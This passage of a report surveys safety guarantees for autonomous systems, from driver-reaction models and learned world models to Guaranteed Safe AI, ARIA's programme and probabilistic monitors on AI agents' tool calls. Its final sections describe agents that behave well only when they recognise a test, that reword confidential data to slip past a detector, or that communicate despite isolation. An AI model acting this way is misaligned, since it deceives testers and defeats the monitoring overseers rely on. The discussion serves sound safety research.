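The assumption about people is more doubtful. It says that a small change in the car's motion causes only a small change in a person's path. But a pedestrian at the kerb may cross in front of a car approaching at 7 m/s and wait for one approaching at 7.1 m/s. No useful limit on how much a person's path can change covers such a decision, and crossing decisions are among the reactions that matter most. If engineers estimate the limit from data, the guarantee also depends on the estimate being high enough.

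In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extend the approach to teams of robots whose errors depend on one another. They count each whole mission as one observation, so only the missions have to be independent. One possible requirement is then that at least four of five robots keep their tracking errors within bounds.

### When the feedback is too strong

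Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when any method can succeed. They consider predictors that change the data they predict, such as a credit score that determines who gets a loan and so affects who later defaults. A number L measures the strength of this feedback. If two predictors are a distance d apart, switching from one to the other changes the probability of any event by at most L × d.

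Coverage falls by at most Lε if the deployed predictor is within ε of the one that retraining settles on. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, a 90% guarantee becomes an 85% guarantee. Stronger feedback (a larger L) also requires more data, by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is four times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. At L = 1 or above, no method can guarantee both the required coverage and a useful prediction in every environment. A method may still work in a particular environment with strong feedback, but engineers would need to know more about that environment than its value of L.

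None of these studies measured L for drivers around a self-driving car. All the robot tests used simulated people or vehicles, so their coverage figures show how the repairs perform with programmed reactions.

### Planning to influence other drivers

A car can also use people's reactions. A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles and stays out of their way tends to drive defensively. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that accounts for how its own actions will change what another driver does.

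They first used recorded driving to estimate what drivers value, by inverse reinforcement learning. For each plan u_R that the car considers, the model then calculates the driver's best response, u_H*(u_R). The car chooses the plan that maximises

R( u_R, u_H*(u_R) ),

where R is the car's own reward. It carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. The model assumes that the other driver correctly anticipates the car's plan over this short period and responds in the best way.

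Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In a control condition, the car was rewarded only for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, it had an additional reward for a particular effect on the participant:

- To slow participants down, it pulled in front of them.
- To make them move sideways, it occupied two lanes.
- To make them go first at an intersection, it backed up slightly.

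The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. All three had the intended effect, and chance alone would produce differences this large from the control condition in fewer than one in 1,000 experiments. However, participants did not respond exactly as the model predicted. The study measured influence on participants, not safety, and ten people in a simple simulator are too few to reveal rare reactions.

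An error in the reaction model can turn such a manoeuvre into a collision. Suppose a participant drives at 20 m/s and the car pulls in 5 metres ahead at 15 m/s. If the participant brakes at once at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 3 metres before the speeds match, and the plan looks safe. If they are looking at their phone and take 1.5 seconds to react, they hit the car after one second, before they brake.

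Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter. The planner compares many plans and ranks them higher when the model predicts a helpful reaction, so it tends to select plans for which that prediction is too optimistic. A model that is accurate on average over ordinary driving may therefore be much less accurate for the chosen manoeuvres.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that estimates another driver's style or attention as it drives. The car can make a small move to learn more, such as inching forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver yields. Probing this way worked significantly better than passive observation. A safer design would also require every plan to remain collision-free if the other driver does not react, and would use the predicted reaction only to choose among such plans. This would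 sacrifice some of the efficiency that the method was meant to provide.

### Can the driver take over in time?

The person inside the car reacts to the automation too. The guarantee in Li and colleagues' car-following example assumes the driver takes over within a fixed warning time, and the longest reaction time they cited was 2.5 seconds.

Drivers can take much longer when nothing urgent is happening. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control without time pressure. Those who had been watching the road took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those who had been reading took between about 3 and 21 seconds, with a higher median. People would probably respond faster in an emergency, so these times don't show how quickly drivers can take over. But their range shows that an average is a poor basis for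 a guarantee that has to cover the slowest driver.

The system may be unable to warn the driver early enough of some hazards. The lidar in Seshia's lane example has a range of 300 metres, which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in 15 seconds. Even with perfect detection, the car could not give its driver 26 seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle.

R&D World's *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior* (2016) reports on a Stanford University study, which found that resuming control from an automated car affected how drivers steered. A model that switches instantly from "automated" to "normal human driving" leaves out the period in which drivers adjust.

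Drivers' attention also depends on the automation. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash described the safety driver's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. If drivers pay less attention to a system that rarely needs them, making the system more reliable may also make takeovers slower. Response times measured with the earlier version would then underestimate the new ones, for the same reason that old recordings of pedestrians can give too small a margin.

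Warnings can also interfere with one another. Wang and Pinto describe a "psychological refractory period", a short time after one stimulus in which a person cannot respond to the next. A person may therefore respond more slowly to a takeover alarm if it comes right after another alert.

A verifier can avoid relying on a fixed response time by modelling a driver who may respond at any moment or never. The car then needs a safe action that does not depend on the driver. UN Regulation No. 157 requires one for automated lane keeping. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The guarantee then depends on whether the car can stay safe during those seconds and the manoeuvre, which engineers can test more easily than a driver's attention.

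### Simulated road users learned from data

Developers increasingly test cars among simulated road users that have learned their behaviour from recorded traffic. These agents respond to the car under test, whereas vehicles in a replayed recording follow the same path whatever the car does. The self-driving car company Waymo compares such agents in a public competition, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds.

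The score measures how probable the real continuation is, based on those 32 versions. It rates features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and leaving the road separately, then combines the results into a weighted average between 0 and 1. TrajTok, the winning entry in 2025, scored about 0.785. That figure is neither the percentage of its simulated drivers that were realistic nor the probability that a safety test will give the right answer.

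Rare behaviour has little effect on a score of this kind. An action with a probability of 1% is absent from all 32 versions 72% of the time, and most recordings do not contain it either. An agent that never brakes without reason could therefore score almost as well as one that does so at the correct rate.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using importance sampling, which makes dangerous behaviour more frequent in simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a reckless cut-in occurs in one encounter in 10,000. Testers can simulate it in one encounter in 10 and count each resulting crash as 1/1,000 of a crash, so they need far fewer runs to estimate the crash rate. The estimate is unbiased for the modelled traffic, but if real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes,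 the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low.

Liu and colleagues also want tests to include ordinary situations. They cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Tests with only reckless drivers would miss many of these crashes.

Behaviour that the system provokes is harder to check than rare behaviour. Waymo's recordings come from its own vehicles, so they show how people responded to the way those vehicles drove. If another company's car brakes for no visible reason or creeps into an intersection, the agents have to extrapolate. The challenge cannot score that extrapolation, because it compares the agents with what people did around the car that made the recording. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that research on the simulation gap concentrates on realistic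 scenarios, road users and perception, and they caution that realistic content does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests will give the same result. To test an agent's reactions to a new controller, engineers need recordings of people around that controller, so they have to drive it among people before they can rely on the simulation to show whether doing so is safe.

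## Can learned world models extend guarantees to general-purpose AI?

Learned traffic agents imitate only the road users in a scene. A learned world model predicts how the whole scene will change after an action. Typically, one neural network compresses everything observed so far, the history h, into an internal state z, and another predicts what follows each possible action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, describe the two parts in roughly this form:

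z = e(h), and p(next z, reward, safety cost | z, action).

With a learned world model, nobody has to write the environment model E by hand. This matters most for general-purpose AI. An assistant may have to book a flight, edit a database and advise a patient on the same day, so no engineer can list its operating conditions in advance. Engineers could use the learned model as a simulator for testing or as E in a proof.

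### Testing robots in generated video

Robotics already has examples of the first use. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes VeoEval, which runs a robot's control software inside a world simulator based on the video model Veo. The tests cover ordinary and unfamiliar conditions, as well as deliberate attempts to provoke failures. A person watches each generated video and scores whether the robot succeeded.

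The score is useful only if the generated run succeeds or fails as the real run would, a property that Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation. For another system, GigaWorld-1, people rate generated runs on a four-level scale that combines the robot's success with the video's fidelity, and a model is trained to reproduce their ratings. Because the scale combines the two, a low rating cannot show whether the robot failed or the video was inaccurate.

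A simulator can also rank robots correctly while underestimating how often they fail. In an invented example, three versions of a robot succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, and in 70%, 80% and 90% of generated ones. The simulator ranks the versions correctly, but it puts the best one's failure rate at 10% when the real rate is 20%. A developer could use it to choose between versions, but a safety engineer could not rely on it to estimate how often the chosen robot will fail.

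A video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it loses hidden objects or gets causes wrong, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). The paper also describes a world model as a form of compression that should discard irrelevant variation in lighting, texture and background. But which variation is irrelevant depends on the system under test. The reflective strips that hid pedestrians from some automatic brakes are variations in lighting and texture, so a model could discard them and still predict very well how pedestrians walk.

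### Two histories with the same reward

A model can also lose information because of what it is trained to predict. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action.

Suppose a delivery robot approaches a pillar. In one history, it saw a child walk behind the pillar two seconds ago, and in the other, nobody was there. The current camera image is the same in both, and so is the expected reward if it depends only on how soon the parcel arrives. Training a model to predict reward therefore does not teach it to distinguish the histories, and it may assign both the same latent state z. Its later predictions are then the same for both, so a verifier that works with z cannot establish that the robot should slow down only in the first.

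In the introspective modelling example of two identical stretches of road, the sensors never registered the pedestrian. Here, the robot's camera registered the child but the model discarded the information, so a better camera would not help. Training the model to predict a safety cost as well as the reward might help, but only with the hazards that the cost includes.

Average prediction error is a poor guide to such problems. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are allowed or which is safest. Suppose a robot must stay at least 40 centimetres from an obstacle, and passing on the left would leave 38 centimetres while passing on the right would leave 45. A model that overestimates the left-hand gap by 3 centimetres would permit a forbidden path, but overestimating the right-hand gap by 30 centimetres would not change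 the decision. Engineers can check for decision-critical errors only where they know the real outcome or have a better model for comparison.

### World models written as programs

A world model can also be an ordinary program. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one. A person declares the variables, the possible actions, the rules in plain language and some invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. The language model then writes code that calculates the next state. Their software accepts the code if it has the required form and runs on a set of test inputs without breaking an invariant. A second language model can also check the code against the rules.

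The researchers tested this on three small worlds, including a triage queue with a clock and patients who deteriorate. The accepted programs reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each step itself got none of them completely right. A correct program doesn't accumulate errors, but a predictor that is wrong with probability ε at each step stays correct for t steps with a probability of only about (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is 12% for ε = 0.1 and t = 20.

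"Verified" here means only that a program respects the invariants on the test inputs, which is a weaker claim than elsewhere in formal verification. The checks don't establish that the program's rules are right. When a weak language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, although none was correct in all its branches. The 24 runs also compared the programs with hand-written simulators, not with a real hospital. If the declared rules leave out patients who go home before anyone sees them, a correct implementation will leave them out too.

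Schwoebel and colleagues accept this limit. They attribute the remaining error to the specification and to perception, the step from the real world to the program's variables, and they restrict the method to domains whose rules people can write down. In those domains, a program is the better choice for E because an engineer can read it and find the missing patients.

### Neural models with a measured error

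For environments that are harder to specify, Delgrange proposes neural world models that come with an estimate of their error. The network groups observations into abstract states that a verifier can handle. As the agent works, it keeps estimating how far the abstract model departs from what actually happens.

A guarantee could account for that error if it has a known bound. Suppose that at every step, the model's probability for any event in the next state is off by at most ε. Its probability for any event within n steps is then off by at most nε. If ε = 0.001 and n = 100, a calculated risk of 2% means the real risk is at most 12%.

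This works only if ε is valid in every state the agent may reach. Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. A learning agent violates both assumptions whenever it tries something new, as when the warehouse robot takes its rarely used shortcut. Delgrange wants local estimates that the agent updates as it learns, so that the verifier can withhold approval where data are scarce.

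The proposal also uses programs as world models. If the robot finds a corridor blocked, a language model would write a new model of the warehouse in a language that existing model checkers can read, then revise it in response to their counterexamples. This is a research agenda, not a tested system. A model checker can detect that a program violates its specification, but detecting that it misdescribes the warehouse requires observing the warehouse.

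### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using the scheme of S, E and Φ for AI systems in general. Seshia is one of the co-authors. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

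The world model is necessary because many safety requirements concern outcomes. Whether a piece of advice harms someone, for example, depends on who receives it and what they do next, whereas a proof that a program sorts lists correctly requires no model of the world. The AI itself can remain a black box, since the verifier only needs to check its outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

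| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from, say, the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
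| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A video generator belongs at Level 1. Programs written by language models could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them.

An interval MDP allows for unknown probabilities within one fixed structure. A Level 2 model also allows for uncertainty about the structure, by estimating P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D. Calculating this exactly is usually intractable, but neural networks and sampling can approximate it, and the approximation should improve with more computing power. More computing power does not help with a theory outside the set under consideration, because the model assigns it no probability.

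Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people non-deterministically, with a set of possible behaviours for each person. In conversation, this creates the same problem as the driver who could do anything in the cut-in example. If a patient may do anything after reading an assistant's reply, some of those actions are harmful whatever the reply is, so the verifier will reject every reply. The specification could instead limit how much a reply raises the risk of harm compared with no reply, but calculating this requires a model of how replies change what people do.

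The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. People disagree about which borderline cases count as harmful, and judging a reply may depend on many facts about the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but it would require a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs.

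Their broad definition of a guarantee includes formal proofs, upper bounds on the probability of harm, and estimates of such bounds that converge as computing resources grow. An engineer cannot tell from convergence alone how far off the current estimate is, so a system could meet the definition and still offer little that a regulator could use.

### What critics doubt

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by someone who helped release the paper, names two critiques as the most substantive: Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Some of the sharpest objections are in the discussion below the post.

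The post recommends the approach for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A reader commented: "Can you sketch out how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology?" The reader expects the approach to fail in this case, unless it amounts to not building such systems or to restricting them to tasks with formally checkable answers. If they are restricted, the reader asks what share of economically valuable work remains. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the restriction that makes a proof possible may exclude most of what people want a general-purpose assistant for.

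Another comment calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations of this kind can be "non-vacuous", that is, narrow enough to prove anything useful. The models of braking cars and climbing aircraft show that this is possible for motion, where physics limits what can happen, but they offer no starting point for modelling how someone responds to an argument. The laws of physics are not enough even for physical harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

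The same commenter approves of run-time monitoring but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a proof of Ψ ⇒ Φ guarantees Φ only when Ψ holds, which is a reason to monitor Ψ. Dalrymple and colleagues say that relevant parts of the world model should be open to auditing or monitoring while the system runs.

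Another critic accused advocates of believing in "failure rates of 0%" for complex systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now a technical lead at the British research agency ARIA, replied that the specification may allow a stated probability of harm. The goal therefore need not be zero failures, but his reply doesn't establish whether anyone can calculate a trustworthy probability.

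Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is 37%. To reach 99% over the same 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000, and establishing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 independent steps without an error. Those steps would also have to resemble future ones, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

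They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works. A model good enough for that can be far too narrow for a proof, which has to cover everything that could go wrong.

Proponents' remaining answer, and the best argument for the approach, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Other people can then examine and monitor those assumptions, even if they cannot prove them.

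### ARIA changes course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. The programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a framework for verifying it.

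The programme has since changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

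The second change was to the programme's intended applications. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes and turned mainly to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also accepts funding applications on a rolling basis and reviews them quarterly.

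Theoretical work on world models continues, for example in the University of Bristol project "Event Structures as World Models", which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active. Modelling a real domain takes a lot of labour. To model pharmaceutical supply chains in an earlier application project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

ARIA says it moved to cybersecurity because AI is progressing quickly and the threat is urgent. The move also makes E much easier to write. One early candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. A firewall receives traffic as packets of data, so a verifier can assume that any packet may arrive at any time, as it does with requests to a device driver. In an earlier American military research programme, HACMS, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers,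 including on a manned helicopter.

The AI writes the firewall and its proof, and a small trusted program checks the proof. The guarantee covers only the firewall, not what the AI might do elsewhere, so this is a different aim from verifying a general-purpose AI. Ammann still plans to extend the tools to energy grids, medical devices and scientific models, and expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. For some scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

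### Verifying what a software agent does

AI agents that use software tools already need some kind of guarantee. Their environment consists of files, programs, websites and users, and parts of it follow exact rules. For instance, a copy of a confidential file is always confidential. Other parts are uncertain, since a program that removes personal data may miss some of it.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this mixture. When the agent tries to use a tool, the monitor pauses it, works out the state that would result, and blocks the action if the risk of breaking a security policy is too high. The policy and the effects of each tool are written as logical rules.

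Older monitors turn every uncertain fact into a yes or no before they apply the rules. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of mentioning a confidential client and another message a 25% chance. An older monitor with a 50% threshold treats both as harmless, but the probability that at least one mentions the client is between 45% and 70%.

The paper's main example is an agent that removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. The monitor has three estimates:

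- file A is sensitive with probability 0.9;
- file B is sensitive with probability 0.2;
- the removal tool fails with probability 0.1.

Sensitive data leak if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the tool fails. If the three facts are independent, A leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But they may not be independent, because the tool may fail on precisely the kind of data that A contains.

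The monitor therefore considers every joint distribution that fits the three estimates and takes the one with the highest risk. This is one such distribution:

| Probability | A sensitive | Tool fails | B sensitive | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10% | No | No | No | No |

The columns add up to the required 90%, 10% and 20%, and the risk of a leak is 30%. No distribution can give a higher risk, because A leaks at most as often as the tool fails, and B adds at most 20%. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this one, but would allow it if it assumed independence. The difference can be much larger when an agent runs the same tool twice on the same file. Assuming independence lowers the estimated risk of failure from 10% to 1%, although the second run will probably miss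 whatever the first one missed.

An exact search has to consider every combination of facts, about a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 465 numbers. Every real distribution satisfies the resulting constraints, but so do some sets of numbers that match no real distribution. The calculated maximum can therefore be too high but never too low, so it is an over-approximation, like a generous E.

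The new method was tested on recorded agent runs with randomly generated probabilities, where an action should be blocked if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold. The method blocked all such actions. On a set of terminal commands, it never blocked one unnecessarily and took about 0.2 seconds on average. A method that sampled the facts independently blocked only 60% to 70% of the actions that should be blocked. This was probably due less to independence than to drawing each probability at random from its permitted range, because the method blocked 83% to 96% when it used the upper ends of the ranges instead. All these scores measure agreement with the calculated worst case, not leaks prevented.

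Worst-case risk estimates become more conservative as a task grows longer. If an agent merges 20 files and each has a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 20 × 5% = 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues identify this conservatism as their main limitation. Users can reduce it by telling the monitor which facts are related, but this adds assumptions about the environment.

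The guarantee also depends on the tools' measured failure rates, which the method assumes attackers cannot influence. But an attacker who can choose the text a detector reads will look for text it misses, so a rate measured on ordinary documents may be far too low. People's responses to a system are already difficult to model, and an attacker responds deliberately to defeat it. The monitor also needs a rule for every tool, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues concede that real agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance.

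Even the boundary of the environment is an assumption that can be wrong, since agents meant to be isolated may find a way to communicate with each other.

### Simulated users and recognised tests

An agent's environment also includes its users, and developers can use a language model to simulate them in tests. Wang and colleagues' advice about world models as evaluators also applies to simulated users. The results are informative only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and its simulated conditions cover real use. A simulated user that learned from similar text to the agent may phrase requests as the agent expects, while a real customer might leave out the order number or give up halfway. Developers could measure the difference with the paired design used for driving simulators, giving the same tasks to real and simulated users and comparing outcomes task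 by task.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason testing alone cannot rule out deception, since a system could detect features that occur only in the test environment.

This can badly mislead testers. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will see a violation in only one test in 2,000 on average. They then have a 61% chance of seeing none in 1,000 tests, in which case they would conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, although it is 1% in service. More tests of the same kind would not correct the error, because they would only estimate the 0.05% rate seen in testing more precisely.

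A monitor on tool calls is less exposed to this problem because it applies the same rules whether or not the agent believes it is being tested. It loses that advantage if the agent can influence the monitor's inputs, for example by rewording confidential data until the detector no longer recognises it. The agent is then acting as an attacker, a case the failure rates exclude.
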